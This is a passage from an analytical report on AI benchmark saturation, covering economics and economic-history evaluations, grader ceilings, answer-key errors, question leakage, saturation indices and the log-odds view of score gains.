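| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 62.1% | 73.6% |
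| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 80.6% | 87.7% |

Most models relied too much on the earlier study. In the pairs with different effects, the 19 models averaged 55.8% accuracy when given only the setting in question, but 44.3% when also given the earlier study's result. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Testing all 415 pairs together would largely hide the problem, because copying the earlier result every time scores 70.1%, not far below the models' average of 74.8%.

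More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. In smaller tests with GPT-5 models, going from minimal to low effort improved accuracy on the harder tasks, but further increases brought no consistent gain. When Lee and colleagues raised effort from low to high in GPT-5 models and turned reasoning on in Claude Haiku, accuracy with misreported results fell by an average of 9.7 points. Writing out the steps helped models count letters, but longer reasoning can't supply facts about a labour market that are missing from both the question and the model's memory.

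The models were worst at predicting that a study would find no significant effect, with an average accuracy of 19.2%. Some of the room for improvement may be out of reach, because statistical significance depends partly on sample size and luck, and a short description of the setting may reveal neither. The ceiling on this benchmark is therefore below 100%, but nobody knows by how much.

Three economists each answered ten questions per task, which is too few people and questions for their scores to serve as a human benchmark. They scored higher than the average closed model when effects differed between settings (47.2% against 36.3% on the same questions), but much lower when the earlier result was false (23.3% against 50.3%).

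Models might also have memorized the published studies. Lee and colleagues checked this with 101 new pairs in which the study to be predicted came out as a working paper after August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.2% on the new pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6's improved. The average for closed models fell by 4.7 points. Memorization may have helped some models, but the new pairs also came from a wider range of studies and may have been harder.

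### How much room is left at each level

The evidence that models have reached a ceiling on textbook problems is indirect. A reasoning model from 2024 could already solve problems on which other models at the time were guessing, and by 2026 even an average model solved more than half of a set of graduate problems. It would be surprising if the best models still struggled to find an equilibrium price. High scores on MMLU's undergraduate economics questions are weaker evidence, because the questions are multiple choice and STEER-ME showed how much a list of options can help. A better check would be to give a current frontier model newly generated STEER-ME questions without the options.

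In mid-2026, models still had measurable room to improve on graduate problems, at least in their default modes. We don't know how much room would remain if the newest models could reason for as long as they needed. If the best score rose to 95%, problems with irrelevant passages would become more informative than the clean ones, because they could still distinguish between models that had all mastered the standard material.

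Causal judgement in context has the least certain ceiling. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% on pairs with different effects comes from only 124 questions, so chance could shift it by about seven points in either direction. But its 47-point lead over GPT-4o on these pairs is far too large to be chance. On the easier task, with a single setting to consider, the lead was only 18 points, so that task alone would show less than half of the improvement.

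## Can answers to economic-history questions get much better?

Answers to economic-history questions can probably get much better, although many readers might not notice. There seems to be no benchmark of economic-history questions, so the evidence comes from tests of general history and of work with old business records. The best models are close to the ceiling on a school history exam but have scored far below it on specialist questions. Essays are harder to assess because a flat score may reflect the grader's limits.

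### Cowen's claim and Mowshowitz's reply

In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (Marginal Revolution, July 2025), Tyler Cowen argued that AI benchmarks concentrate on much harder problems than people usually bring to a chatbot. When economists measure living standards, they weight goods by how much of them people buy. Cowen would similarly weight AI tasks by the time people spend on them or, better, by what they would pay for them. His examples include legal advice, homework, travel plans and recipes.

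He expected such a measure to show faster progress since late 2022 than many benchmarks do, but much slower progress from then on. He wrote that many answers "are so good already that they just can't get that much better", or will improve only slowly. For instance, legal advice can't improve much once it is correct.

Economic history isn't on Cowen's list, but another of his posts, *How to think about AI progress* (Marginal Revolution, September 2025), gives two examples of answers with little room to improve. "Strawberry" will still have three r's in ten years, and models already give the right count. Answers to "what is the meaning of life?" won't get much better because the question is too loosely specified. The question of why industrialisation began in Britain falls between the two, since it is clear enough for some answers to be better than others, but nobody can look up the right one.

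Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack, replied in July that he did not think "even on current queries, LLM answers are anywhere close to optimal", particularly in how well they take account of the user's context and situation. One of his readers suspected that Cowen could add "for Tyler Cowen" to a question and get an answer to his taste. If that works, it is presumably because models have trained on his many years of published writing, an advantage most users lack.

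Cowen's next review also suggests that history answers still had room to improve. In *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (Marginal Revolution, August 2025), he wrote that GPT-5 did "much better than o3", which OpenAI had released only four months earlier, on his topics of interest. He praised its speed on complex questions about economics and history, and had been asking it about Irish coinage disputes of 1724. This is one user's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best answers in his fields had almost stopped improving.

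### Which qualities have a ceiling?

Suppose a student asks why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. A competent answer will mention high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth buying. It will probably add practical science, secure property rights and overseas trade. The answer could still improve in several ways, only some of which have a limit.

| Quality | What the best possible answer would do | Is there a ceiling? |
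|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Get every date, wage and coal price right, or give an honest range | Yes, but gaps in the surviving evidence limit how precise anyone can be |
| Sourcing | Cite only works that exist and that support the point | Yes for the citations it gives, but there may always be more sources to find |
| Depth | Test the explanations against each other, for instance by asking why the rich Netherlands didn't industrialise first | No fixed one, although the reader's patience limits the length |
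| Originality | Offer a convincing explanation or piece of evidence that nobody has put forward | No |
| Fit to the reader | Start from what this student knows and needs | Yes, but it differs for each reader, and a model can't reach it without knowing who is asking |

Cowen's argument works best for factual accuracy, and Mowshowitz's reply is mainly about fit. But even accuracy had room to improve in 2025. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-5, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, called fewer hallucinations, or invented facts, the most important gain, followed by better writing. He also found the fast version not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality, so someone who used only that version could easily have concluded that progress had stopped.

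Even well-read people can miss a sourcing error. Mind Matters (2025), a polemical site, recounts that Cowen once supported an argument with a Francis Bacon quotation, with book, chapter and section, that ChatGPT had made up. The case comes from an older model, but readers still can't tell a real reference from a convincing fake without looking it up.

### How well do models know history?

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review published in June, lists three benchmarks for history and archaeology. They cover past societies, artefacts and ancient scripts, but none focuses on economic history.

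Hauser, Kondor and colleagues introduced the benchmark on past societies, HiST-LLM, in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* in 2024. It draws on a databank of about 36,000 facts covering more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question gives a society, a period and a feature such as writing. The model must identify whether the feature was present or absent, and whether historians have direct evidence for this or only infer it.

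GPT-4 Turbo did best of the seven models, with a balanced accuracy of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to each of the four possible answers, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. The same model had scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, so the specialist test left far more room for improvement.

These results are now old, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists only the seven original models. The ceiling on scores is also uncertain because experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the facts, although Hauser and colleagues expected further review to change fewer than 5% of the rest. Historians also disagree widely on some points. For example, estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million.

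More recent models can score close to full marks on school history exams. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the students averaged 44.1%. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

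The remaining errors often came from misusing historical sources. In the hardest question, the models had to decide which of two passages from a chronicle described later events. Six of the eight models failed at every attempt. They judged the order by comparing the passages' content, without considering who had written them and in what context.

Models had much more room to improve on specialist questions. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. None of the 18 models reached 30 out of 100 on the three tasks of explaining terms, presenting facts and reasoning about history. Qwen3-235B came first with 28.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, and GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 with its reasoning mode on. All of these models are at least about a year old.

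Turning on the reasoning mode made little difference. It raised GPT-5.2's score by three points but barely changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. As on the questions about economic effects, the models may have lacked the facts.

But a score below 30 doesn't necessarily mean a poor answer by human standards. Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students. Historians who could consult reference works did far better than the best models on terms and facts, but the models were competitive on historical reasoning. Much of the measurable room for improvement was therefore in factual knowledge, which Cowen treats as nearly complete.

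In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that performance collapses when tests move from multiple choice to open-ended answers, from Western to global history, and from questions that models may have seen in training to ones they haven't. He concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current frontier models. That conclusion looks too strong given the comparison with historians in China, but the pattern he describes is a good reason not to judge a model's essays by its multiple-choice score.

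### Work with business records

Economic historians also improve their answers by finding new evidence, such as wages in old account books. Models can help by reading scanned documents. Willison (2025) stresses that the historian Benjamin Breen gave models original documents to work from in his experiments. This is a different test from asking them what they remember.

*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), a paper on German patents from 1877 to 1918, describes several economic-history projects that used language models. One used GPT-4o to sort sentences about guilds in colonial Latin America into economic categories, and another used Gemini to extract information from Swedish firms' reports. The paper calls for rigorous benchmarks for this kind of work.

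The University of Basel's RISE Humanities Data Benchmark covers some of it. The table shows the best results by late 2026 on five tasks that involve commercial documents.

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe adverts in old German type | 99.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Read index cards of companies on a British blacklist in the 1940s | 96.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Extract names and places from a mining company's minutes | 95.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
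| Extract names, dates and places from Swiss business letters | 89.0 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Extract entries from printed lists of companies | 61.2 | Grok 4.6 |

There is almost nothing left to gain on the adverts. On the company lists, the best score rose only from 59.8 (GPT-5) to 61.2 (Grok 4.6) in about seven months. That is still nearly 40 points below 100, so it looks more like stagnation than saturation, unless errors in the answer key or the scoring have lowered the highest achievable score. The way the test is run may also affect scores. Two runs of Claude Fable 5.1 in the same week scored 43.6 and 53.8, a gap of 10.2 points, compared with 1.4 points between GPT-5 and Grok 4.6.

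### Grading with a rubric

Historians have to decide which questions are worth asking, and a test that requires an answer key leaves out that part of their work. The historian Dan Cohen, who failed the history questions he tried in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, observed that the benchmark implicitly defines intelligence as giving correct answers to complicated questions.

The usual substitute for an answer key is a rubric, a list of features that earn or lose points. A rubric for the question about Britain might offer 10 points in total, including 3 for explaining why the Netherlands didn't industrialise first, and deduct 2 for an invented quotation. An essay that earned 6 points but contained such a quotation would score 4 out of 10, or 40%.

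Gao and colleagues had historians write 10,891 grading criteria, an average of 27 per question, and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to decide whether each answer met them. They chose DeepSeek-R1 from six candidates because its grades agreed best with historians' grades on a sample of 50 answers, with a correlation of 0.77. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured its own answers. It came second on the three main tasks.

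An answer can earn points only for what the rubric's writers thought to include. In this rubric, 59% of the criteria concern organising facts, and fewer than 1% concern integrating different viewpoints. The models also did worst on the viewpoint criteria. Most met 2% to 12% of them, and the best met 23%. A model could therefore become much better at weighing rival explanations while its total score hardly changed, even though the more advanced skills carry more weight.

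The historians also discarded questions that were too contested for them to agree on stable criteria. They might well have dropped a question like the one about Britain. Rubrics work best where historians largely agree, but much of the remaining room for depth and originality is in contested questions.

A rubric partly measures how well an answer suits its reader. The commercial models averaged 23.8 when told to give a professional answer and 19.9 when told to reason step by step. Their knowledge was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how they used it. A user who doesn't know how to ask like a historian may get a worse answer than the model could give, which supports Mowshowitz's point.

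Cowen raised a more basic objection in a conversation on Marginal Revolution with Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor hires experts to help train and test AI models. Cowen cited Immanuel Kant's view that taste is what a rubric can't capture. Foody replied that people with good taste can instead choose repeatedly between two answers until a model learns their preferences. This avoids defining quality in advance, but it works only if the people choosing can recognise the better answer.

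### The grader's ceiling

For every grader, there is a level of quality above which all answers look equally good. That level can be well below the quality of the best possible answer, and scores stop rising when models reach it.

On the Polish exams, for example, seven of the eight models scored close to 15 out of 15 on the essays, so essay scores no longer distinguished them. Trzoss and colleagues then looked at topics on which they expected the writer to reject or qualify a thesis, such as the claim that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 wrongly argued for the thesis in two-thirds of its essays. Yet essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side.

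The official marking scheme doesn't measure whether a model is getting better or worse at reaching a sound conclusion. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rejected the thesis in 78% of the essays where it should have, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 33%, but their marks were almost the same. These percentages come from only a few essays per model, so the decline may be partly chance. One could still defend the scheme, since a student who argues well for a doubtful thesis has shown some skill.

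Specialists may notice faults that other readers miss. For Astral Codex Ten's *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, readers submitted questions that were too hard to google, and the blog's writer put them to Claude Opus 4.6. One reader asked where people first spoke Proto-Semitic, the ancestor of Arabic and Hebrew. In the blog's discussion of the answers, one person complained of mismatched dates and was confident of finding a better answer in an hour with Google Scholar. Another pointed out that Claude had said there was no consensus, and added that experts always object to what an answer emphasises. Someone new to the subject could not have judged who was right.

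Comparing two answers has the same problem. Suppose a new model writes a better essay than the old one on each of 100 questions. A perfect judge would choose the new essay 100 times. A judge who recognises the better essay 77% of the time would choose it about 77 times, and one who guesses would choose it about 50 times, the same result as if the new model were no better.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models judge open-ended work, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree on 77%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and found scores near the 50% expected from guessing, with GPT-6.2 Astra below 50%. With so few pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten points, so the rerun doesn't show that models have become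 worse judges. But it gives no sign that they have improved, even though the same generation of models set records elsewhere.

If experts disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, it's unfair to expect a model to match them all. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) therefore compares how closely AI judges and individual human reviewers agree with a panel on 70 research proposals. Historians comparing two essays might agree with each other more or less often than reviewers of research proposals do.

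Some qualities are also easier to see than others. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used six models to write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human work on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Models evidently had plenty of room to improve at producing useful original ideas, but the gap would have looked smallest to a reader who judged mainly by the writing.

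When essay scores stop rising, a tester can check whether the grader is reliable by adding known errors to good essays. In an essay about Britain, these might be a false coal price, an invented reference and a conclusion that contradicts the evidence. If the scores barely fall, the grader would probably also miss the improvement in a new model that makes fewer such errors.

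## Why does a benchmark score stop rising?

A benchmark score can stop rising because models have mastered the task. Other common causes are errors in the answer key, too few questions to reveal a further gain, questions that have leaked into training data, and a weakness that all the models share. A tester needs more evidence than the score to tell these causes apart, and several may affect the same benchmark.

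| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Mastery | Models also succeed on new questions, and do so every time |
| Errors in the key | Experts who recheck the missed questions side with the models, or can't agree on an answer |
| Sampling noise | The gaps between models are no larger than chance could produce |
| Leaked questions | Scores fall on new questions of the same difficulty |
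| Shared weakness | Different models keep failing the same kind of question, although the key is right |

### Errors in the answer key

Some questions in MMLU, the broad knowledge test that featured in the 2025 debate about a slowdown, are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In some, the answer key marks the wrong option. Others have two correct options or none, or refer to a missing equation. One logic question treats two equivalent formulas as different.

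If models lost the point on every faulty question, MMLU's ceiling would be about 93.5%. GPT-4's score of 86% would then have left 7.5 points of headroom instead of 14. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because a model can sometimes guess the intended answer to an unclear question.

Faulty questions were much more common in some subjects than in others. In virology, 57% of the questions the experts checked were faulty. Ten leading models of the time all scored between 86% and 93% on the sound virology questions but between 55% and 60% on the full set, so the full-set scores could be mistaken for a limit on what models could do.

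Rechecking thousands of questions by hand is slow. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions sampled from 15 older benchmarks to several frontier models and inspected only the questions that at least one model had missed. Good models will often disagree with a wrong answer key, and they will often disagree with one another about an ambiguous question.

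One of these benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which frontier models were scoring about 95%. Vendrow and colleagues put its error rate at about 5%, but in their sample of 300 questions they discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, a total of 9%. One discarded problem mentions ten cow stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next.

On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The other failures included real mistakes, although many researchers had assumed that faulty questions explained all the errors that models still made on such tests.

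This shortcut misses any faulty question on which every model gives the key's answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for unusual patterns in many models' answers. For example, a question may be faulty if strong models miss it more often than weak ones. When experts reviewed the questions this method flagged across nine benchmarks, they found that up to 84% were faulty.

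### Too few questions to see a difference

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, on which experts with doctorates score 65%. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the top three models in September 2026 were Gemini 3.1 Pro with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Gemini's score equals 189 correct answers, and it leads GPT-5.6 Sol by half a question. The standard error of that lead (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about two percentage points, so the scores are too close to rank the three models reliably.

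Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes it as clearly saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model.

Suppose a future model gets the same 189 questions right, plus some of the nine that Gemini missed. A common standard is to accept a difference as real only if two equally good models would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. Six extra correct answers would meet this standard, but five would not. If the answer key were wrong on just four of the nine, the new model could gain at most five, too few to show that it was better. Akhtar and colleagues list no known quality problems for GPQA Diamond.

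Differences near the top are expensive to detect because they are so small. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, using the 95% test. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference between accuracies of 98% and 99% takes about 2,300 questions per model, compared with only about 200 for 80% and 90%. The error rate halves in both cases, but detecting this near the top takes more than ten times as many questions.

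Models are usually tested on the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, which makes the comparison between them more precise. In the best case, where the better model never misses a question that the other gets right, about 800 questions are enough to tell 98% from 99%. That is still four times the size of GPQA Diamond. Score gains also shrink near the top even when ability grows steadily, because the score follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases.

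### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling. Stagnation may end when someone finds a better method. Letter counting was stagnant before reasoning models. Another example, which Akhtar and colleagues give in slides on their study, is the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

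Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅, both written as fractions. For a test with n questions, the calculation is as follows:

1. Replace n with a smaller "effective" size, which by default is its square root: n_eff = √n.
2. Estimate the standard error of each score: SE(s) = √[s(1 − s) ÷ n_eff].
3. Combine the two into the standard error of the gap: SE_gap = √[SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²].
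4. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE_gap.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

An S near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

If a benchmark has 400 questions, a top score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 92%, the default treats it as if it had only 20 questions.

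| | Effective size of 20 | All 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.8 points | 1.7 points |
| R | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| S | 0.86 (high) | 0.05 (low) |

The same scores therefore count as high saturation under one setting and low saturation under the other. Even a low-saturation result doesn't establish that the two models differ, because R would have to reach 1.96 to pass the 95% significance test, and S would then be 0.02.

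Akhtar and colleagues reduce the test size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no measured noise. The adjustment makes comparisons between benchmarks more even, but it overstates the chance error in each score. The table shows its effect on five benchmarks they discuss in detail. The last column gives R recalculated with every question counted.

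| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S | R (default) | R (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.88 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.15 |
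| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.70 |

With the default, even a gap of 11.4 points on 2,500 questions fails the 95% test. With every question counted, the last three benchmarks in the table pass, including LiveCodeBench, which the index rates as highly saturated. The true amount of noise is probably between these two estimates. Counting every question accounts only for the chance selection of test questions, but public leaderboards often combine results from different set-ups, which adds variation.

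The first two rows also show why the index can't identify mastery. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on Math-500, but only about 79% on LiveBench. Both benchmarks are rated as having very high saturation because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. They interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation.

Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were very high. These counts depend heavily on the settings used to measure saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18% of all 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they ignored test size, 23% did, and when they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated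 than about how many are saturated.

### Which benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from the reports that AI companies published with new models between 2022 and 2025. They recorded features such as each benchmark's age, size and authorship to see which were correlated with saturation.

High or very high saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the features together. The sample may understate the effect of age because it excludes benchmarks without up-to-date leaderboards, and testers tend to stop using a benchmark once models have solved it, as Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond.

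The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. More questions make it easier to tell models apart, but part of this result comes from the index's formula, which gives the larger of two benchmarks a lower S even when their scores are identical.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, could still distinguish between models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to authorship.

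Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable difference in saturation between benchmarks that kept their test questions private and those that didn't. They conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. They also found no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and the 31 with open-ended answers, a comparison for which they had more data.

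### Leaked questions

Keeping test questions private matters because models learn from internet text, which includes many test questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA online. Models tended to score higher on leaked questions and lower on badly written ones.

A leak therefore raises scores at first. But if models have memorised most of a test, their scores will be close to the ceiling, and later models can't score much higher even if they have learned more. The flat line then looks like mastery. The best check is a new question of the same kind and difficulty, as "cranberry" was for letter counting.

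Errors in the answer key can also help expose a leak. A model that works out its own answers should usually lose the point when the key is wrong. Gema and colleagues found that in MMLU's professional law and formal logic sections, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models had memorised MMLU's answers, including the wrong ones.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks on which GPT-5 scored 65%, has both problems. Experts had already reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three experts on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. According to the site Useful Machines, OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

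That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could solve none of them without having seen the expected solution, the highest score it could earn honestly would be about 84%. This figure is rough, because some of the 82 may be solvable despite their faults. Training on the same software projects also raises scores. Since these two effects work in opposite directions, a plausible total may be a poor measure of a model's skill.

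OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The share of its 731 public tasks that frontier models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark too, using software that reviews the models' attempts and flags likely faults in the tasks.

### Weaknesses that models share

When the answer key is sound and the score is well below the ceiling, models may be bad at something the benchmark tests. The strongest sign is that different models make the same mistake more often than they would by chance. Vendrow and colleagues found that when asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

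Most of the models in that study also failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". They took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. One failure like this could be a fluke, so a tester would need to try similar questions before concluding that models have trouble with this kind of sentence.

These results come from models available in January 2025, and newer ones may have overcome both weaknesses. The method is still useful for telling a shared weakness from noise or a faulty answer key. Noise would scatter the errors across questions, and rechecking would expose a faulty key. A shared weakness persists even with a corrected key and new questions.

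### When a high average hides unreliability

Vendrow and colleagues argue that researchers tend to retire a benchmark when scores reach 90% to 95%, so developers have little reason to fix their models' remaining errors. A user who needs the right answer every time may care about those errors more than about the average score.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this kind of reliability in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

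The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations in a family.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. If its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it always gets wrong, the drop will be smaller.

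The stricter scoring also showed differences between models that the average had almost hidden. The top five models were within about two points of one another on a single try, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once was 80 points higher than the rate of succeeding every time. Judged only by single-try scores, the benchmark could have seemed saturated while models still had plenty of room to become more reliable.

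Kelly and colleagues also found that the models shared a weakness in answering questions about what is in a picture, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. A model that misreads the picture will reason from the wrong facts.

These scores probably understate how reliable models are on everyday easy questions, because an original question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection rule may also put those five models at a disadvantage against newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Most people can do these tasks, but a person who answered all 544 questions several times would also make some mistakes, so a perfect consistency score may be more than humans would achieve.

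## How can steady progress look like a slowdown?

Percentage scores rise in smaller and smaller steps as they approach 100%, so models that improve at a constant rate can seem to be slowing down. Conversely, scores in the middle of a benchmark's range may climb steadily even though ability is growing more slowly than before. Converting percentages to a scale without an upper limit reveals both effects, but it is doubtful whether any such scale measures capability in equal units.

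### The S-shaped curve

Psychologists developed item response theory in the 1950s to score exams, and test-makers still use it. According to the theory, the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between two numbers, the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Nobody can observe this latent ability directly, so researchers infer it from many test results. In the simplest version, the formula is:

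chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. As ability grows, the chance follows an S-shaped curve that starts near 0%, is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 100%.

The relationship becomes a straight line if we replace the percentage with log-odds. The odds are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

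log-odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. A 73% chance means odds of 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of 1. Each extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds, however high they already are.

Suppose all the questions on a benchmark are equally difficult, and the best model's ability grows by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain (points) | Error rate | Questions per error |
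|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 26.9% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.7% | 21.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.8% | 55.6 |

The yearly gain in accuracy shrinks from 23 points to 3, although ability grows at the same rate throughout. The error rate falls by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, then 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6. This factor approaches 2.7 because each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, and when nearly every answer is right, that is almost the same as dividing the error rate by 2.7.

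### A slowdown hidden in the middle

Suppose the best model starts at log-odds of −3, gains two units in the first year and then one unit in each of the next two. Its scores are 5%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The yearly gains of 22, 23 and 23 points look like a straight line on a chart, even though ability grows half as fast after the first year. The slowdown doesn't show because the model has moved from the flat bottom of the curve to the steep middle, where each unit of ability adds more points.

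Both effects may have shaped the history of MMLU, on which GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, less than four points above GPT-4. Converting these scores to log-odds requires adjusting for guessing, which yields about 25%, and for MMLU's ceiling of about 93.5%. With those limits, the log-odds rose by 3.1 in the roughly three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by 0.8 in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1.

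The yearly gain therefore fell from 14 percentage points to 2, but only from about 1.0 to 0.4 in log-odds. The S-shaped curve explains much, but not all, of the flattening. However, GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so its score may understate what the best models could do in 2025.

Log-odds are also less reliable near the top of a test, where they depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. If MMLU's ceiling were 100%, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 would be 0.4 units instead of 0.8. Chance also has a larger effect there, because each answer changes the log-odds more. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, going from 99 correct answers to 104 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 189 to 194 adds 0.84. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, even though the model might miss a question on a longer test.

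### Questions of mixed difficulty

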